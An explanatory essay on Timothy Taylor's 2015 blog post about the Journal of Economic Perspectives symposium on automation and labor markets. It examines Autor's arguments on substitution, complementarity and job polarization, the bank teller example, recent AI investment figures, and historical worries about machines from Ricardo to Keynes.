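# Timothy Taylor on the 2015 Journal of Economic Perspectives symposium on automation and jobs

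## The symposium and what Taylor drew from it

In the summer of 2015 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published three papers on what automation does to jobs and pay. Timothy Taylor, the journal's managing editor, discussed them on 7 August on his blog, Conversable Economist, under the title "How Automation Affects Labor Markets: Rise of the New Artisans". Economists have argued for more than two centuries about whether machines put people out of work, and the three papers approached the question from labor economics, economic history and robotics. Taylor's post mostly summarizes the labor economist's paper and adds a few judgements of his own.

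### The journal and its managing editor

The American Economic Association's *Journal of Economic Perspectives* first appeared in 1987 and is published quarterly, free to all readers. It aims to explain economic research to people outside the specialty that produced it. In the *Foreword* to the first issue, Stiglitz, Shapiro and Taylor (1987) complained that economists wrote research papers for fellow specialists, while in the general press they mostly gave their political beliefs and their estimates of consequences. They intended the new journal to fill the gap between these two kinds of writing. The editors solicit most of the articles themselves and turn away highly mathematical papers, according to the association's *Editorial Policy*.

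A symposium in the Journal of Economic Perspectives is a group of papers on one theme that the editors publish together. The first issue had one on the US Tax Reform Act of 1986. The American Economic Association (2015) lists three for Summer 2015, with "Automation and Labor Markets" first.

Joseph Stiglitz, the founding editor, hired Taylor in 1986 to help start the journal. In Conversable Economist's *On the Job for 100 Issues of JEP* (2012), Taylor describes the work as reading prominent economists closely and then asking them questions until they have explained everything to him. He is not the editor, a role that passes from one academic economist to another. David Autor of MIT, who wrote the longest of the three papers, was editor from 2009 to 2014, and Taylor discloses in the post that this made Autor his boss. The American Economic Association's *Editors* page lists Enrico Moretti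 as editor from 2015 to 2019, so Autor had already stepped down when the symposium appeared. But Taylor was still writing about papers that his own journal had published and that he had presumably helped to edit, so his post is best read as a well-informed introduction rather than an outside review.

### The setting and the three papers

Many people were worried about automation in 2015. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, quotes a widely discussed book, *The Second Machine Age* (2014), in which Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT argued that there had never been a worse time to be a worker with only ordinary skills. According to Reason's *Are Robots Going to Steal Our Jobs?*, a much-cited 2013 Oxford study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put 47 percent of American jobs at risk of automation within two decades. In February 2015 the Hamilton Project, a policy group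 at the Brookings Institution, brought Brynjolfsson, McAfee, Autor and the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers together in Washington. Pathe (2015), in *Will your job exist in the future*, reports Brynjolfsson's warning that the new machines were replacing minds as well as muscles. Autor and Summers doubted that the change was that fast. The Roosevelt Institute's *The One Where Larry Summers Demolished the Robots and Skills Arguments* (2015), an openly partisan account, quotes Summers at length. He said that output per worker ought to jump whether machines help workers or push them out, but the productivity figures for the previous dozen years were dismal. A shop does not fire its cashiers before the machines that replace them work. Summers thought the real shortage was of jobs, and he called better training "an evasion".

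Economists who study automation divide a job into tasks, and a machine may take over some of them and leave the others alone. Substitution means that a machine does a task that a worker used to do, such as calculating a company's payroll. Complementarity means that a machine makes the tasks that workers still do more valuable. Taylor's own job shows both, in an example from Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026). He used to walk to the library stacks to look up an article that an author had cited. The internet now substitutes for that walk, and it complements his work of checking citations because he can check many more articles from his desk.

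Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by machines replacing workers faster than new work appears. The term applies to the economy as a whole, so the loss of one occupation is not enough to establish it. Taylor notes in the same 2026 post that the United States had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators in 1950. Machines substituted for them completely, and the job disappeared. This would have been technological unemployment only if the operators, and the people who would have followed them into the job, had found no other work.

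Autor asks why two centuries of labor-saving machines have not wiped out most jobs, and answers that commentators overstate how much machines replace workers and ignore how machines complement them. He also finds that computers have reduced the share of jobs in the middle of the pay scale, and predicts that this will not continue indefinitely. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, compare economists' fears about machines between the late eighteenth century and the Great Depression with today's. They conclude that predictions of widespread technological unemployment were mostly wrong, but that displaced workers suffered real harm. Pratt (2015), in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, likens the state of robotics to the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago, and credits advances in computing,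 data storage and communications. Gill Pratt, a roboticist then about to leave DARPA, the US military's research agency, expected great benefits but also "a disruptive economic force", in a passage that appears in Discover's *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means*.

### The post of 7 August 2015

Taylor opens by asking whether coming improvements in automation and robotics would lead to mass unemployment and, if not, how they would affect the distribution of wages. After the disclosure about Autor, he spends roughly two thirds of the post on Autor's paper, much of it in long quotations.

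Taylor begins with Autor's framework, which considers not only how machines replace workers but also how they complement them, how easily workers can move into new jobs, and what people buy as their incomes rise. He introduces each of these in a sentence or two and leaves the rest to Autor. Nearly all of this is summary, but Taylor adds an illustration of his own. If modern workers had no machines or computers, only a stick from the forest for tilling fields and killing prey, their standard of living would collapse. He rightly calls this obvious, and he clearly accepts complementarity in the broad sense. The illustration doesn't show that every worker gains, however, because machines can make workers as a group far richer while some of them lose, as in Autor's example of a construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator.

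In Autor's account of the previous few decades, information technology changed the mix of jobs more than their number. Employment grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale at the expense of the middle, a pattern economists call job polarization. Taylor adds as evidence that US unemployment stayed below 5.5 percent for nearly four years before the Great Recession took hold in 2008, and had fallen back into that range by the summer of 2015. Autor relies on a longer record, in which the share of Americans in work rose over the twentieth century and unemployment shows no apparent long-run increase. Autor's evidence is better because it includes the share of people in work, while the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Mokyr and colleagues report that in March 2015 unemployment was 6.0 percent among people whose education ended with high school and 3.5 percent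 among those with a bachelor's degree. The two groups' labor force participation rates also differed by 17 percentage points, a gap that can exist even when national unemployment is low.

Taylor then turns to the forecast that gave the post its title. He calls it interesting that Autor does not expect polarization to last, and quotes two full paragraphs on the middle-skill jobs that Autor thinks will survive. These include the jobs of the "new artisans", the economist Lawrence Katz's name for workers who combine technical tasks with dealing with people. Autor uses the phrase once, near the end of his paper, and labels the surrounding argument a prediction and a conjecture. Taylor put the phrase in his headline, and although he never writes that he believes the forecast, a reader who skims could easily mistake the rise of the new artisans for an established finding.

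Taylor also ends the quotation one paragraph too early. In the next sentence, Autor admits to "one obvious catch", which is that American schools and training programs may not be able to produce such workers. He then puts education at the center of any long-term strategy, and notes that the United States took four decades to make high school universal the last time it faced such a change. Without the catch, the forecast looks much more reassuring than Autor made it. Summers had attacked the appeal to training only months before, at an event where Autor was on the platform, and Taylor does not discuss that dispute either.

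Taylor's post represents the historians' paper least well. He introduces it in one sentence and then reprints most of the abstract, which lists three worries: joblessness, the moral harm of bad work or of no work, and an end to progress. In the abstract, the historians promise perspective on whether this time is different but don't give their answer, so someone who read only the post would learn what economists had worried about for two hundred years but not whether they had been right.

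Taylor discusses Pratt briefly at the end, where he finally takes a position. "Pratt persuades me, at least," he writes, that robots will before long handle any "associative memory problem" as well as people do. Associative memory is, roughly, the ability to recall stored experience that fits the current situation. Taylor takes the claim to cover a wide array of jobs in which someone senses and recognizes their surroundings, considers a list of things to be done, and acts without supervision. He then quotes Pratt as saying that robots still could not turn examples into general understanding, and suggests that the new artisans will do work that requires this ability.

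This endorsement fits awkwardly with the earlier part of the post. Taylor had reported, following Autor, that low-paid manual jobs grew because machines could not easily do them. Cleaning, serving food or guarding a building takes visual recognition and constant adjustment to the surroundings, according to Autor. If Pratt was right, robots would soon acquire a good part of those abilities, and the growing low-paid jobs would be exposed to automation along with the shrinking middle-paid ones. Taylor does not remark on this. He ends with a warning, which he attributes to Pratt, that change may come too fast for workers and labor market institutions to adjust.

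### What Taylor left out

The most surprising omission from Taylor's August post is Autor's main worked example, the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States quadrupled in fifteen years, yet the country had slightly more tellers in 2010 than in 1980. Five months earlier, in Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), Taylor had admitted that he would have guessed the opposite, and had set out the explanation given by James Bessen, the economist who collected the figures. Perhaps he did not want to repeat himself, but without the example the August post explains complementarity almost entirely in the abstract.

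Taylor also leaves out most of what Autor writes about machine learning, in which a computer infers how to do a task from examples instead of following written rules. Autor spends several pages on it because much of his argument depends on programmers being unable to write rules for things people do without knowing how they do them, and machine learning might overcome that limit. Autor reports that some researchers expected the method to match or exceed human abilities, while others expected it to keep missing the important exceptions. Taylor quotes only a skeptical remark that such programs may have trouble reasoning about what objects are for.

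Taylor also omits Autor's figures for the best-paid work. He reports that high-skill jobs had grown in number and in pay. Autor finds this over the whole period since 1979, but he also gives a section to a slowdown after 2000 that he regards as a problem for his own thesis. Between 1999 and 2007, the top fifth of occupations, ranked by skill, did not increase its share of employment.

The largest gap in Taylor's discussion is how income would be shared. He asks how automation will change wages, but not who will own the machines or what governments might do about it. Autor briefly addresses these questions. Most people live by selling their labor, he reasons, and labor earns an income because it is scarce. If machines made labor superfluous, society would be very rich but would have lost its main way of distributing income. He cites models in which a jump in robot productivity enriches one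 generation of owners, while the young face weaker demand for their work and, in some cases, cannot borrow to pay for training. In those models, a suitable tax on capital allows nearly everyone to gain. Autor does not think machines are close to making labor superfluous, and he expects scarcity to remain the main economic problem, but he also expects conflict over distribution to persist however rich a society becomes.

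Mokyr and colleagues write that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with the productivity gains of the Industrial Revolution. They also find that work is unevenly spread today. Americans who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, while college graduates gained less than one. Part of the gain for the less educated came from lost employment.

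### Taylor's later posts

Taylor returned to the symposium in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), a post about Wassily Leontief's 1982 prediction that computers would make human labor less and less necessary. He recommends the historians' paper for its long-term perspective, and his own view is clearer than in 2015. He argues that unemployment had not climbed steadily since 1982, so the harm from technology was dislocated workers and unequal wages. He was not convinced that computers were more disruptive than earlier machines, since farming had shrunk from 25 to 30 percent of American workers to 2 or 3 percent in about fifty years. He also offers remedies, which he had not done in 2015: higher taxes on high incomes, subsidies that raise low wages, and public spending in areas such as schools, retraining and transport.

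In March 2026 Taylor returned to AI and work on Conversable Economist, discussing a paper by Autor, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson without mentioning the 2015 papers. The central question is still whether a machine replaces workers or makes them more productive, and Taylor still thinks it obvious that many jobs will change. But he now gives more weight to choice. He reports the three economists' worry that business habits and incentives favor replacing workers, and their complaint that the US tax code treats spending on machinery better than spending on training. Taylor himself concludes that how people use AI will depend on the incentives and beliefs of firms, managers and workers as well as on technical advances. He does not mention Pratt's robots in either post, although they were the one part of the symposium he had said persuaded him.

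## How automation changes employment and pay

The main framework in Taylor's post has three factors: the balance of substitution and complementarity, the elasticity of labor supply (how readily workers move into an occupation when its pay rises), and the income elasticity of demand (how strongly spending on a product rises as people get richer). A worker can benefit from one factor and be hurt by another. Autor states that new technology need not raise employment or leave everyone better off.

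### The O-ring model

The case for complementarity leans on a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. Its name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Production is a chain of steps, and if any one step fails, the whole product fails. In the simplest version each step has a reliability between 0 and 1, and expected output, as a share of full output, is the product of all the reliabilities:

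Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

In a process with one human step and two machine steps, each machine with a reliability of 0.6, a worker who improves from 0.8 to 0.9 raises output from 0.288 to 0.324 of full output, a gain of 0.036. If better machines have a reliability of 0.95 each, the same improvement by the worker raises output from 0.722 to 0.812, a gain of 0.090. The better machines make the worker's improvement two and a half times as valuable.

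The argument holds only if people still do one of the steps. The same arithmetic has a less comforting implication, which neither Autor nor Taylor mentions. Suppose a worker performs the human step at 0.8 and engineers can build a machine that performs it at 0.95. Replacing the worker adds 0.054 of full output when the other two steps run at 0.6, and 0.135 when they run at 0.95. So automating most of a job makes a good worker more valuable, but it also increases the reward for automating the rest by the same factor. Who gains depends on whether anyone can build a machine for the remaining step. Autor thought that in many cases nobody soon would, because people cannot write down rules for how they do such tasks (Polanyi's paradox).

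### Entry and demand

Even when machines make a task more valuable, the people who do it may not earn more. If many others can do the same task, they will enter the field and their competition will erase the gain. Autor cites an extreme example from the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti, who studied American real estate brokers in 2003. Rising house prices increased the commission on each sale, but enough new brokers entered the business to cancel the entire average wage gain.

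The professions are harder to enter because many require both college and a graduate degree, so new entrants take at least five to ten years to arrive. Young Americans, particularly men, were also slow to respond to the rising pay of graduates. Among men with less than ten years of work experience, those with a college education supplied about 40 percent of hours worked in 1975 and almost the same share in 2005. The share rose to 52 percent by 2012, which suggests that the barrier mainly delays competition rather than preventing it.

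Demand matters because a machine that halves the labor needed to make a product leaves employment in that industry unchanged only if people buy twice as much of it. Food purchases did not rise enough to offset the labor saved. Farming employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, and households spent a falling share of their income on food. Health care's share of spending, however, rose as its technology improved. Money that people save on one product can also create work in other industries. Cars put blacksmiths and stable hands out of work, but motels and fast-food restaurants grew up to serve drivers. Richer people also eat out more and pay for more haircuts and cleaning, work that machines have hardly changed.

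Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Hardly anyone chooses to do so. People have taken some of the gain as shorter hours and longer retirement, but they have spent most of it, so demand kept up as productivity rose over the century. This is good evidence that rising productivity need not reduce the total number of jobs, but it was no help to a blacksmith whose own work disappeared. Autor adds that no economic law guarantees every adult a living.

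### Bank tellers before and after 2010

Autor uses bank tellers to show how these factors combine. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Bessen found that the machines had two opposing effects on teller jobs. Each branch needed fewer tellers, and the number per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004. But this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number in urban areas rose by more than 40 percent. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling credit cards, loans and investments.

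The figures do not show that cheaper branches alone kept the tellers in work. If a bank has 100 branches with 15 tellers each and the number per branch falls by a third, it needs 150 branches, an increase of 50 percent, to keep all 1,500 tellers. An increase of 40 percent would leave it with 1,400. Nobody can work out the actual change in employment from these figures, because both of Bessen's figures are minimums, the branch count covers only urban areas, and the three periods differ. Many states were also relaxing their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s, as Taylor pointed out on Conversable Economist in March 2015, so banks might have expanded in those years even without cash machines. Despite both changes, tellers fell as a share of American workers.

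The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, a page in the US government's guide to occupations, gives 339,200 teller jobs in 2025, down 39 percent from the 560,000 that the page's 2012 edition gave for 2010. The decline may well have begun before 2010, since the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* counted 607,960 tellers. If so, Autor's comparison of 1980 with 2010 misses both the peak and the start of the decline.

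Bessen's explanation for the growth now works in reverse, as banks close branches. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the closures to technological change, as customers deposit checks by phone and stop visiting. It also expects fewer tellers in each remaining branch, because newer cash machines can issue cards and video kiosks let one teller serve several locations. Oks (2026) distinguishes between the effects of cash machines and phones in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. A cash machine took over one task inside a branch that customers still visited, while a banking app removes much of the reason to visit. Without those visits, there is no larger process left in which the teller's work can be the valuable part.

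Tellers' pay has fared much better than their employment. According to the two editions of the guide, the median teller earned 71 percent of the median for all American workers in 2010 and 84 percent in 2025. A general rise in low wages would produce the same figures. The remaining tellers may also do more valuable work, as the O-ring model would predict, but I would not put much weight on that explanation, because a high school diploma and short training on the job are still enough to enter the occupation, and the guide still describes the job mainly as processing routine transactions.

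Autor had warned against treating tellers as typical, and what happened to them fits easily within his framework. People once cited tellers as reassurance that the number of jobs can grow alongside the number of machines, but the example now shows that this growth can last for decades and then stop.

### Routine tasks and job polarization

In 2003, Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane introduced a distinction between routine and other tasks that explains which jobs computers were likely to replace. They called a task routine, whether or not it was dull, if people could write down its steps completely enough for a programmer to have a machine do it. Simple bookkeeping, filing and repeating one exact movement on a production line are all routine in this sense, and they were the core of many jobs in the middle of the pay scale. Employers had a strong incentive to use computers for such tasks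 because, by William Nordhaus's estimate, the cost of a standard set of computations had fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since the days of manual computing, with most of the fall after 1980.

Autor divides the remaining work into abstract tasks, which require problem-solving, intuition and persuasion, and manual tasks, which require adapting physically, recognizing objects and speech, and dealing with people in person. Managers and professionals do most of the abstract tasks, while cleaners, cooks, guards and home health aides do most of the manual ones. These two groups are at opposite ends of the pay scale, so computers that take over routine tasks reduce the share of jobs in the middle. Sales, office, production, craft, operator and laborer jobs made up 60 percent of American employment in 1979, 49 percent in 2007 and 46 percent in 2012.

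The same thing happened in all 16 European economies for which Autor reports figures. Middle-paid jobs' share of employment there fell by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points between 1993 and 2010. That makes a purely American cause unlikely, but it doesn't show that computers were responsible, because trade and offshoring also reached all these countries. Autor calls it foolish to credit any single cause. Automation also doesn't always polarize employment. Between 1940 and 1980, machines greatly reduced farm employment and the share of workers who were operators and laborers, but clerical and sales jobs grew, so people who left physical work could move into better jobs.

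Polarization of jobs did not bring lasting polarization of pay, and the three factors help explain why. At the top of the pay scale, computers gave lawyers, doctors and engineers easier access to information, demand for their services grew, and newcomers needed years to qualify. All three factors favored higher pay. At the bottom, computers did little to raise cleaners' productivity. Demand for cleaning and employment in it still grew, because people buy more cleaning as their incomes rise. But almost anyone can take the job, including people who have just lost an office or factory job, and these new workers held wages down.

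Wages in manual jobs rose in the 1990s, when employers were short of workers, and fell after 2000 even as the number of these jobs grew faster. Autor has only a "strong hunch" that displaced middle-skill workers caused the fall, though the timing mostly fits. Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt, of the Economic Policy Institute and its collaborators, disputed the pattern of job growth, arguing in 2013 that low-wage service jobs did not begin to grow until the 2000s. Autor replies that other work with up-to-date occupation codes contradicts them, but concedes that economists can reasonably dispute how much job polarization explains about wage inequality.

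The low unemployment that Taylor cited on Conversable Economist is evidence against the claim that computers had already caused mass joblessness. It shows little else, because unemployment figures don't capture moves between jobs, such as a bookkeeper becoming a cleaner. Taylor's good years before the 2008 recession fall mostly within the period from 1999 to 2007, when real wages fell in roughly the lowest-paid 15 percent of occupations. Unemployment also depends heavily on total spending in the economy. A US government commission concluded in 1966 that general demand did more than technology to determine how many people lost work and for how long.

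Employment in the decade after Autor wrote his paper is a better test. It grew by 13 percent in the United States between 2014 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so there was no sign that machines were reducing the total number of jobs. Because the figure stops in 2024, it is little evidence of how the much more capable AI systems of the past two years affect employment.

### The forecast of new artisans

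Autor expected polarization to stop because he thought employers could not split up the remaining middle-skill jobs. He conjectured that quality would drop substantially if a machine did the technical part and a low-paid worker did the rest. A radiology technician, for example, operates a complicated machine and also positions a frightened patient, and an electrician applies technical rules in buildings that don't exactly match the drawings. His other examples include phlebotomists, plumbers, car mechanics and some marketing staff. He also cites a 2015 paper by Harry Holzer in which "new middle skill jobs" were growing rapidly while traditional production and clerical jobs shrank.

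The conjecture is plausible for the electrician, but it depends on how employers organize work, and they have often managed to separate tasks that once went together. Autor describes a warehouse that used the Kiva system, which Amazon had bought in 2012. Software decided where everything went, robots brought the shelves, and a laser pointer showed the worker which object to pick up. The worker still did the tasks that needed hands and eyes but no longer did the planning. Warehouse pickers were never middle-skill workers, so this is not a direct counterexample, but it is the same division of labor that he thought would fail elsewhere.

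Tellers fit the forecast less well. By Bessen's account they had become something close to new artisans, combining financial procedures with personal service, but the occupation then lost two jobs in five. Being good with people did not protect them once customers found they could bank without seeing a teller. I think such skills protect a job only if the customer needs, or at least wants, a person to be there, a condition the forecast leaves out. Patients need someone to take a blood sample, but people depositing checks mostly don't need a teller.

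It is also unclear what would prove the forecast wrong. Autor wrote that polarization would not continue "indefinitely" and that a "significant stratum" of middle-skill jobs would persist in coming decades, but he gave no date or number. His measure of middle-skill jobs also doesn't match the jobs he had in mind. It counts technicians as high-skill, presumably including his radiology technicians, so the new artisans could flourish while the measured middle kept shrinking.

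Official projections offer mild support at best. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects total employment to grow by only 3.1 percent between 2024 and 2034, with most of the gains in health care and social assistance and in professional, scientific and technical services, and most of the losses in retail. Growth in health care creates jobs for phlebotomists but also for low-paid home health aides, and the sector total doesn't separate the two. Traditional middle-skill clerical work should keep shrinking, and the Bureau projects that jobs for financial clerks will fall by 7 percent between 2025 and 2035.

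Such projections can miss badly. In 2012 the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected online and mobile banking to reduce demand for tellers, but the 2012 edition of *Tellers* still projected 567,300 of them for 2020. The bureau's count for May 2020 was 423,570. That was early in the pandemic, but the number has kept falling since.

### The investment test

The most serious problem for Autor's account in 2015 was that high-skill occupations, at the top of the pay scale, had stopped gaining share of employment after 2000. Displacement also seemed to be reaching more skilled occupations. In the 1980s, the most skilled occupation to lose share was at about the 45th percentile of skill, but after 1999 the losses reached above the 75th. One explanation was that computers had begun to replace professionals.

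Autor replied that if firms were replacing professionals with computers, they would be buying a great many computers. But private investment in information processing equipment and software was only 3.5 percent of GDP in early 2014, a level last seen in 1995. He suspected instead that the collapse of technology spending after the dot-com boom had reduced demand for skilled workers.

This answer was weaker than it looked because computing power had become so cheap that firms could buy far more of it every year without spending a larger share of GDP. Spending on computing could therefore stay flat as a share of GDP even while computers replaced many workers.

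The test now gives a different result. FRED's *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software* (2026), the St. Louis Fed's data series for the same category, shows spending at an annual rate of $1,466 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about 4.6 percent of a GDP of roughly $32 trillion. In the first quarter of 2026 spending rose to $1,562 billion, 19 percent more than a year earlier. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that growth continued in the third quarter, with investment rising at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in computers and related equipment and 9.6 percent in software. Data centers and other information-processing hardware now attract more investment than housing, according to Ma (2026) in *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone*.

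The surge in investment that Autor looked for and did not find has arrived, so he can no longer cite its absence to defend his view. He argued that replacing professionals with computers would cause a surge, but other things could cause one too. The companies behind this one are building data centers because they expect to sell AI services for many purposes. The statistics also don't show whose work the hardware does, only who buys it. If a law firm rents an AI system and hires fewer paralegals, the investment appears in the accounts of the company that owns the data center.

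The boom may also create fewer American jobs than its size suggests. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from US growth as investment in computers and software added. Because the imports have few domestic substitutes, Menzie Chinn, the economist who writes the blog, suspects that the spending does little to stimulate the rest of the economy, except where it pays for building data centers and power stations. That construction employs electricians, whose work is on Autor's list of durable middle-skill jobs, but demand for them during the boom is a poor guide to how many the country will need after it ends.

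The present surge in technology investment could settle why demand for skilled workers slowed after 2000. If Autor was right that weak technology spending held it back, demand should now be reviving. If professional employment stalls while investment stays this high, his explanation will look much less plausible, and the one he set aside will look much more plausible.

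## Two centuries of worry about machines

Mokyr and colleagues trace worries about machines back to the 1760s, while Autor's evidence on computers begins in 1979. The worries are joblessness, degrading work (or no work at all), and an end to progress. Fear of an end to progress is hard to reconcile with fear of joblessness, since machines that stop improving also stop displacing people. Both fears were nonetheless common in 2015, and the historians note that such anxieties often appear when growth is weak.

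### Ricardo and the wage fund

Early economists disagreed about whether machines would cause unemployment. James Steuart thought in 1767 that they would do so only if they arrived very suddenly, and then only for a time. Five years later Thomas Mortimer wrote that he hoped never to see sawmills, because they would put thousands of useful workers out of a job. David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the early nineteenth century, at first agreed with Steuart and told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. He withdrew that opinion in a chapter he added to his main book in 1821.

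Ricardo's argument rests on the idea of a wage fund. Employers pay wages out of a stock of food and other necessities, so employment falls when the stock shrinks. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo imagines a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. In a normal year the workers produce goods worth £15,000. The capitalist consumes £2,000 of this as profit and keeps £13,000 for the next year's wages. One year he has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of goods. Counting the machine, he is as rich as before, but after taking his £2,000 he has £5,500 left for wages, a fall of 58 percent. He has no reason to object as long as the machine and the remaining workers still earn him £2,000 a year.

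The workers' loss lasts only as long as the capitalist consumes all his profit. If he saved half of it, he would rebuild the missing £7,500 in seven and a half years, even if the savings earned nothing. Ricardo likewise expected cheaper goods to encourage saving, and thought the savings would soon exceed the fund that the machine had used up. He also thought that in practice inventions came gradually and mostly used new capital, not money already used for wages.

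Mokyr and colleagues are unfair to present Ricardo as a brilliant man who was "so terribly wrong" about the overall demand for labor. Earlier in the same paper, they correctly report that he considered the case in which machines harm workers a narrow one and expected demand for labor to recover.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, suspect that events changed Ricardo's mind. He had rejected a similar argument in 1817. He then entered Parliament and sat on a committee on poor relief while cotton weavers were protesting about their pay. Their explanation is plausible, though nobody has found direct proof. They also quote a June 1821 letter in which he went further than in the book. If machines could do all the work people did, he wrote, "there would be no demand for labor."

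### Luddites, weavers and wages

Mokyr and colleagues find that the Industrial Revolution did not cause large-scale technological unemployment. Workers complained about long factory hours, which would be unlikely if work were scarce. They also doubt that the Luddites, who broke machines from 1811 to 1816, acted mainly out of fear for their jobs. In Nottingham the workers' main grievances were low wages and working practices. In Lancashire the machines were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. The wool-croppers of Yorkshire, however, clearly meant to slow mechanization. The Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, in which farm workers smashed threshing machines, were aimed as much at cheap Irish labor as at the machines.

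Acemoglu and Johnson agree that there was no mass unemployment, but their figures show that workers can be badly hurt without it. In 1806 Britain had 184,000 handloom weavers of cotton, most of whom worked at home, and they earned about 240 old pence a week, twice a factory worker's pay. By 1820 there were 240,000 of them earning 99 pence a week, and by 1830 the wage was 75 pence. Between 200,000 and 250,000 people were still weaving by hand in the early 1830s. The historians write that factories "quite rapidly wiped out" the handloom weavers after 1815, but the weavers' pay collapsed long before their jobs disappeared, so a count of jobs alone would have shown little sign of the harm.

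The power loom cannot be the whole explanation for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, though Acemoglu and Johnson blame it. Britain had only 14,150 power looms in 1820, when most of the fall had already happened, and the early ones were hardly faster than a handloom. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and the number of handloom weavers had more than doubled since 1788. Much of the early fall seems to have come from an elastic labor supply, as with Autor's real estate brokers. The power loom then made recovery impossible, and at least 100,000 were in use by 1833.

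Spinning had gone differently. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of labor to spin 100 pounds of cotton, and by about 1795 it took 300. The cheap yarn had to be woven, so many displaced spinners became weavers. When weaving was mechanized, spinning already had been, and no other industry was growing fast enough to employ the weavers. Mechanization helped workers when the next step in production still needed many people.

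Wages across the whole economy rose very slowly. Charles Feinstein, whom Mokyr and colleagues cite, estimated that they hardly grew before 1815 and that in the mid-1850s they were still less than 30 percent above their 1780s level. Economic historians have argued for decades about which price index to use. Real wages rose between 1770 and 1833 by 21 percent on Feinstein's figures and 40 percent on Gregory Clark's, but even the higher figure is only about half a percent a year.

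Acemoglu and Johnson think workers share in the gains from machines only if technology also creates new tasks for them and they have the power to bargain. In Britain such tasks were not widespread until after about 1850. Fewer than 10 percent of men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. This account improves on the historians' because it offers a reason why wages eventually rose. But new tasks, votes and unions all spread in the same period, so British history cannot show which of them mattered most. As Mokyr pointed out in earlier work, and Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge, war, bad weather and rapid population growth also held living standards down, so machines were not the only cause of flat wages.

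### Degrading work, and too little of it

Adam Smith, who praised the division of labor, also warned in 1776 that a life spent on a few simple operations makes a person stupid and ignorant. Factories added fines, locked gates and fixed hours. Mokyr and colleagues take these complaints seriously but caution against idealizing work before the factories. People may have worked short weeks then because they were ill and underfed.

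Today's critics often object to irregular hours instead. In a summary of the paper for the LSE Business Review, the historians point out this reversal and see little reason to doubt that workers can adjust to work patterns like those that existed before factories. But weavers working at home chose their own hours, whereas employers set the hours of on-call shop assistants. According to the historians' own paper, almost half of part-time workers get only a week's notice of their schedule.

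The opposite fear is that people will have too little to do. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that his generation's grandchildren might work fifteen hours a week and struggle to fill the rest of their time. He had some grounds for this, since the working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930. At that pace it would have reached about 25 hours by 2015. In the rich Western economies, annual hours per worker fell from about 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998. Fifteen hours a week is at most 780 hours a year, so Keynes was right that hours would fall, but in 1998 people still worked about twice as much as he expected, with three decades of his forecast remaining.

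Mokyr and colleagues doubt that people need jobs to live well. Landowners did without them for centuries. Entertainment is also cheap and varied now, whereas leisure before industry involved "a fair amount of sitting in the dark". But landowners had an income and high standing, so their example is weak evidence about people who lose both when they lose a job.

### Whether progress will run out

The physicist Albert Michelson wrote in 1903 that the important laws of physics had all been discovered. In 1938 the economist Alvin Hansen feared that innovation was exhausted, and several economists had revived the idea by 2015. Mokyr and colleagues expected progress to continue for at least a few decades. Old solutions create new problems, as when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and firms and countries must keep inventing to compete. Research tools also keep improving. The cost of sequencing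 a human genome fell from $3 billion to about $5,000 by 2013. Better tools are the best of these reasons because they make discoveries more likely, while need and rivalry only give people reasons to search.

Mokyr, who won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, returned to the subject in his Nobel lecture, which Taylor discusses in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026). Growth that comes from more capital, wider trade or better institutions eventually slows. Growth from new knowledge may not, because science provides "ladders" to fruit that was out of reach. Lasers, for example, have helped scientists confirm the existence of gravitational waves and analyze rocks on Mars. Such cases show that one discovery can lead to many others, but not that science will keep providing ladders. Mokyr's own doubts are about whether governments and companies will respond in time to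 climate change and aging populations.

### Comparative advantage and the horses

The machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced strength and dexterity but could not reason, read or hear. Mokyr and colleagues grant that artificial intelligence and robotics might change this, and that it is "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different. They give two reasons for confidence. People will invent products nobody can yet imagine, and new occupations will come with them. Comparative advantage, which means giving up less than others to do a task, will also leave most workers with something useful to do.

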